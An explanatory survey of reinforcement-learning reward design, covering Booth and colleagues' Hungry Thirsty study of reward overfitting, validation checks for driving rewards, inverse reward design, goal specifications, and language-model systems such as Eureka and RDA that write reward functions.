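A designer who has several reasonable rewards for one task usually can't tell from the formulas which will train the best policy. The reward design problem from the first section, a search for the reward whose trained policy scores highest, goes back to Singh, Lewis and Barto's *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, give it four parts: an environment E, a set 𝓡 of candidate rewards, a learning algorithm 𝒜 and the score F. The problem is to find

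R* = argmax F(𝒜(E, R)) over all R in 𝓡.

The formulation includes the learning algorithm, so changing the algorithm can change the best reward even if the task and the score stay the same. It also assumes that there is a score, F. A workshop owner who wants as few late jobs as possible can compare any two rewards by training on each and counting late jobs, but an owner who can't say whether one very late job is worse than two slightly late ones has no F to use. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) let the score depend on a written instruction as well as the policy, but someone or something still has to judge how well the policy follows the instruction.

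### Trial and error in a small world

Most designers write a reward, train an agent, look at the result and edit the reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. Booth and colleagues also studied the consequences in Hungry Thirsty, a grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then has to return to the water to drink. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry.

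A reward function for this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did on the task metric during training. They then changed one training setting, ranked the functions again, and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

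| Settings compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

Ignoring ties, two rankings with a tau of 0.12 agree on 56% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted when it beats another under the settings its designer used but loses to it over a wider range of settings.

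Changing the discount factor can change which policy is optimal, so some rewards may do worse because they now favor different behavior. Changing the learning rate affects only how the agent learns, so the 0.11 is clearer evidence of overfitting. Random variation in training also lowers the correlation. Each ranking used ten agents per reward, but the paper's table doesn't report tau for two batches of agents trained with identical settings, which would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

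Some of the differences are certainly real. One reward gives 0.1 when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 further training runs at each discount factor, agents with this reward spent about 94,000 of 400,000 steps fed at 0.8, but only about 12,600 at 0.99.

Booth and colleagues also compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards. Tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25, with the highest value for PPO and A2C. For both, the best of the 107 rewards was the task metric itself.

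### What thirty experts submitted

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. They checked each submitted reward by computing its optimal policy directly, so the learning algorithm could not have caused a failure. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards had an optimal policy that did as well as possible on the task metric. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did, and the other 16 (53%) failed to encode the task.

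These are two of the invalid rewards, next to the task metric:

| State | Task metric | Participant P25 | Participant P23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1 | 1 |

P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being only hungry is better than being only thirsty, and being both hungry and thirsty is worst. The rewards follow this order, but the optimal policy under them is to stay at the water and drink forever.

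Adding up the rewards for one trip shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the grid P25 used, and the agent happens not to get thirsty on the way. It then eats for ten steps on average before it gets thirsty and goes back to the water.

| | Steps | P25's reward | Task metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food | 9 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Eat until thirsty | 10 | 8.65 | 10 |
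| Walk back | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| **Whole trip** | 28 | **2.35** | **10** |
| **Stay and drink instead** | 28 | **8.4** | **0** |

The agent would also get thirsty before reaching the food on about 61% of its trips, which makes leaving the water even less attractive.

P25 had graded each state separately, but the agent adds up the grades over time. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the experts thought as P25 did, and only 30% remarked on how rewards accumulate. P23, one of that 30%, said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet submitted a reward function that gives 0.5 for that state. It works when the food is close, but when the food is in the opposite corner, the agent stays at the water.

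Almost all the experts (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone. Many also submitted a worse reward than one they had already tried. Of 22 experts who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid for at least the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. P20, for example, tried a reward that led to 138,092 fed steps with the algorithm DDQN and then submitted one that led to 1,031.

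The figure of 15 out of 22 may be too high. An earlier reward counted as better if it led to 20,000 more fed steps over 5,000 runs, or only four per run, with any of three algorithms. Averages in this experiment can vary by more than 20,000 steps. One reward scored 232,055 with DDQN in ten training runs, but about 139,000 when Booth and colleagues repeated the test 30 times. They had picked that reward because its results were extreme, so some drop was likely. Still, a 20,000-step difference could be due to chance in several of the 15 cases.

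Booth and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one task, for which everybody knows the right metric. Their definition of overfitting also ignores the order in which designers try things, such as testing the same reward several times with one algorithm before trying another. They recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the task and once as a training setting that the designer may tune. The workshop could then train on whatever reward works best and still report total tardiness.

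### Checking a reward before training

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose eight checks for reward functions that don't depend on the learning algorithm. Four find definite faults: shaping without a guarantee of safety, a ranking of runs that contradicts what people agree on, too much or too little tolerance for risk, and loopholes that trained agents exploit. The other four give warnings about missing outcomes, outcomes that the reward counts twice, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions of the problem.

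The check on risk looks for the point at which the reward is indifferent between two options. In the driving example from the first section, a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. If the probability of a crash is p, driving is as good as staying parked when

10(1 − p) − 50p = 0,

or p = 1/6. An agent with this reward would set off whenever the chance of a crash was below one in six. To lower that threshold to one in a million, the designer would have to set the return for a crash at about −10 million.

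Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, and most of the rewards failed each of the first three. At least 13 of the papers used shaping, such as a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, and pointed out that some of the checks are impractical to do by hand. In heavy traffic, for example, nobody can list every kind of behaviour that a reward might accidentally encourage.

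A person can also rank some example runs and see whether the reward agrees. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure the agreement with the trajectory alignment coefficient:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs of runs that are in the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. This is Kendall's tau again, in a version that allows for ties.

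Suppose the workshop manager ranks four schedules for the four jobs, from best to worst, as BCAD, CABD, ABCD and DBCA. This ranking gives six pairs of schedules to compare with each objective.

| Reward is minus the … | Same order | Opposite order | Tied by the reward | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of late jobs | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Priority-weighted completion time | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Total completion time | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
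| Total tardiness | 2 | 3 | 1 | −0.18 |

Total tardiness fails, though the manager might have expected it to do better. It counts a delay the same whichever customer waits, but the manager ranks last the order that delays the important customer most.

Unlike the EPIC and STARC distances, the coefficient doesn't require a true reward, and potential-based shaping doesn't affect it if all the runs start in the same way. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes it as a score for a reward function combined with a discount factor, which is consistent with Booth and colleagues' finding that a reward can work with one discount factor and fail with another. The coefficient would have revealed P25's mistake if the examples had included a run with regular meals and a run spent drinking. If nobody thinks to include the bad behaviour, as with the car that stops on the ramp,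 a reward can rank all the examples correctly and still fail. The coefficient also gives trivial and disastrous disagreements the same weight.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who chose between rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The practitioners picked rewards that trained good policies 41% more often when they saw the coefficient than when they saw only the reward functions. Seeing it also reduced their reported workload by a factor of 1.5, and 82% preferred having it. The sample is small, and the participants were selecting rewards rather than writing them.

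### Treating a stated reward as evidence

The experts in Booth and colleagues' study often wrote rewards that worked in the easy layouts and failed in the hard ones. Inverse reward design, introduced by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2017, allows for this problem. It treats the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants in the environments they had in mind, and leaves open what they would want elsewhere. For example, a driving reward written with dry roads in mind should not be taken as evidence that wet roads make no difference.

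Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, use the same idea to make rewards easier to write. The designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and a program works out which single reward would best explain them all. It assumes that the probability of stating reward θ′ in environment M, when the true reward is θ, is proportional to

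exp(β × R(ξ′; θ)).

Here ξ′ is the best run in M according to the stated reward, R(ξ′; θ) is that run's return under the true reward, and a larger β means a more reliable designer. The program scales the probabilities for each environment to sum to 1, multiplies them across all the environments, and combines the result with a prior to get a probability for every possible true reward.

Suppose the workshop manager gives job C's customer a priority of 10 on Monday, when the queue contains the usual four jobs. The best order is C A B D, as it is for any priority above 2.5. On Tuesday the same customer has a twelve-hour job, and the only other job takes two hours and has a priority of 1. The manager now gives the customer a priority of 5, which puts the short job first, as any priority below 6 would. The manager's two numbers contradict each other, but a priority between 2.5 and 6 would produce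 both schedules. If the manager is reliable and all priorities were equally likely at first, the program would settle on the middle of that range, about 4.25.

Ratner and colleagues compared this method with writing one reward for all the environments at once, in a grid world and with a robot arm. On average, people took 51.4% less time with separate rewards, and the results had 69.8% less regret in new environments. In the grid world, separate rewards still did significantly better when Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the single rewards, so the gain there did not come only from treating rewards as evidence. The advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the features that mattered, and the two methods did about equally well when every environment contained all of them.

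The participants in the grid-world study saw the desired path and adjusted sliders until the agent followed it. This tests whether people can express a known goal as numbers. It is weaker evidence of how well they do when they are unsure what they want.

### Stating goals instead

People can also specify a task without numbers by stating what should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is at the door". *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) shows that in a deterministic task, any correct goal can be turned into a reward by rewarding the agent only for ending the task when the goal is met. With discounting, the agent then takes the shortest route. Not every reward can be turned into a goal, because a goal describes only the end state and so cannot require a detour.

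Rani and colleagues showed videos of simple robots to people who were mostly new to AI, and asked them to specify the behaviour both as a goal, by selecting facts, and as a reward, by filling in a table of scores for facts and actions.

| Version of the study | Participants | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos highlight facts that change | 5 | 73% | 67% |
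| Scores for facts only, one task | 15 | 67% | 67% |

In the main version, people often listed facts that were true only partway through the video. For example, they included "the robot is holding the suitcase" even though the robot had put it down by the end, so they described a goal that nobody could reach. Highlighting the changes in the video removed most of the difference between goals and rewards.

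The scoring in the main version also favoured rewards over goals. Rani and colleagues counted a reward as correct if the behaviour in the video was one of several optimal ones, but counted an incomplete goal as wrong. Without the cases that had several optimal behaviours, 38% of the rewards were correct, still about twice the share for goals.

People nevertheless preferred goals. They took an average of 149 seconds to write a reward and 82 to write a goal, and they rated the workload at 12.7 out of 20 for rewards and 9.4 for goals. When another 15 people predicted a robot's behaviour from a specification, they were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards. The tasks had only six or seven facts and no randomness, and Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

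Scheduling shows a limit of goals that these tasks could not. "Every job on time" is a clear goal, but no order of the four jobs achieves it. The goal doesn't determine which order is least bad, which is where the five objectives differ.

### Language models that write rewards

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly had language models write the candidates. The best-known early system is Eureka, from that year, which works in a loop:

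1. The language model reads a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the agent observes.
2. It writes a batch of reward functions as computer code, typically with several terms each.
3. A program trains a policy on each reward function.
4. The program scores the policies with a task metric that a person has supplied.
5. The language model receives the best reward function, its score, and a record of how each term changed during training.
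6. It writes a new batch based on that function, and the loop repeats.

In its original configuration, Eureka goes round the loop five times with 16 candidates each time, which means 80 training runs.

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, try to select rewards without a metric supplied by a person. In their system, LEARN-Opt, a language model writes three programs that each measure the policies and choose the best one, and the system selects the policy chosen by the majority. Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times on five tasks, then trained new agents on the resulting rewards with random seeds that the search had not used. The table gives the average of the ten rewards, then the best.

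| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole (error × 1,000, lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 / 4.52 | 5.59 / 3.40 |
| Hover at a point (distance, lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 / 0.34 | 0.75 / 0.39 |
| Four-legged robot (speed) | 7.04 | 5.55 / 7.82 | 5.30 / 8.07 |
| Humanoid robot (speed) | 5.79 | 3.99 / 5.90 | 4.46 / 5.42 |
| Open a cabinet (share of steps open) | 0.36 | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.15 / 0.52 |

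On average, both systems did worse than the original hand-written reward on all five tasks. LEARN-Opt's best reward beat the original on four. But Cardenoso and Caarls picked the best of the ten with their own metrics, using the same four seeds as the figures in the table. LEARN-Opt is meant for people without a metric, who could not have made that choice. The best figures are also somewhat too high because the selection partly favoured lucky results. When LEARN-Opt received a human-written metric for its search, its average for the four-legged robot rose from 5.30 to 7.01.

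Eureka builds on the best candidate so far, whereas RF-Agent keeps every candidate in a tree and chooses which to develop next based on both its score and how little the search has explored its branch. The language model can then change the structure of a reward, adjust its weights, borrow terms from other good candidates, reason about how a line of candidates has improved, or try something different. Gao and colleagues report average scores on seven tasks, using a scale where 0 is the result of training on the task metric and 1 is the result of training on an expert's reward. With GPT-4o-mini, RF-Agent averaged 1.70 and Eureka averaged 0.63. With the larger GPT-4o, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 and Eureka averaged 2.00.

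In *MLREF*, Liu and colleagues reran both systems with a newer language model and compared them with their own, which stores individual reward terms and reuses those that worked. The middle row below excludes the cabinet-opening task.

| | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks, average on the same scale | 2.14 | 2.63 | **3.29** |
| Six tasks, without the cabinet | **1.64** | 1.49 | 1.56 |
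| Ten two-handed tasks, average success rate | 0.66 | 0.65 | **0.71** |

The cabinet task determines the order of the first row. The expert's reward scored 0.11 on it and the task metric 0.04, so each 0.07 counts as one point on the scale. MLREF's 0.997 becomes 13.7 points, while no system gets more than 2.6 on any other task. The choice of units acts as a weight, as it does when a weighted sum measures time in hours instead of minutes. RF-Agent had a clear lead over Eureka in Gao and colleagues' own tests, but no longer had one on the ten two-handed tasks.

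### Looking at the behaviour

A high score on the metric doesn't guarantee the behaviour that people asked for. Lee and colleagues instructed a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. Eureka produced a reward that got the package there, but the robot threw it instead of pushing it. Eureka's loop couldn't detect this because the language model received only numbers.

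The reward-design system RDA has a model watch videos of the trained policies. It divides the instruction into steps and rates each one. In one round, it found that the robot was leaning on the package with its torso instead of using both hands. It then rewrote the reward so that pushing earned no reward unless both hands were touching the package. The robot had already been completing the delivery every time, but its rating for following the instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the search, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

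| Reward written by | Tabletop tasks: followed instruction | Tabletop tasks: succeeded | Humanoid tasks: followed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (dense reward) | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| RDA | **0.95** | **0.90** | **0.70** |

RDA's success rate on the four humanoid tasks was 0.42, slightly below Eureka's. One language model, GPT-5, guided the search, and another, GPT-4.1, produced the ratings. If both models fail to detect the same faults in a video, the ratings won't reflect those faults, so some human ratings would make the result more convincing.

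RDA can't always fix a conflict it creates. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it.

### Does automatic search overfit less?

Automatic search has more opportunity to overfit than a person. The experts in Hungry Thirsty tried 4.1 different rewards on average, while RF-Agent tried 80 for each simpler task and up to 512 for harder ones. With so many candidates, some will score well through luck or because they suit one setting.

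LEARN-Opt's results show signs of this. Its rewards for the four-legged robot produced an average speed of 6.27 with the random seed used in the search, but 5.30 with new seeds. For the cabinet, the average fell from 0.36 to 0.15. Liu and colleagues saw something similar when they removed parts of MLREF. The reduced versions often found rewards that did well in the search, where training was short, but worse in the final test, where training was almost seven times as long. The full version didn't have this problem, but they checked it on only three tasks.

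These tests changed the seed or the length of training. In their main experiments, all four systems used the same learning algorithm for the search and the final test, so the results don't show whether the rewards would work with another algorithm. Booth and colleagues found hardly any agreement between rankings when the algorithm changed. The reward design problem doesn't require rewards to work across algorithms, because it treats the algorithm as fixed.

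Whether this matters depends on whether people need only the policy or will also reuse the reward. Cardenoso and Caarls point out that a reward that works with only one seed is still good enough if it produced a good policy and nobody needs the reward again. But a workshop that retrains its scheduler whenever it buys a machine will need the reward again. Before adopting one, the workshop could train on it with a second algorithm, several new seeds and a different mix of jobs, and compare the results on the task metric. Each of those checks requires a full training run, and Gao and colleagues name the need for repeated training as the main limitation of their own search.
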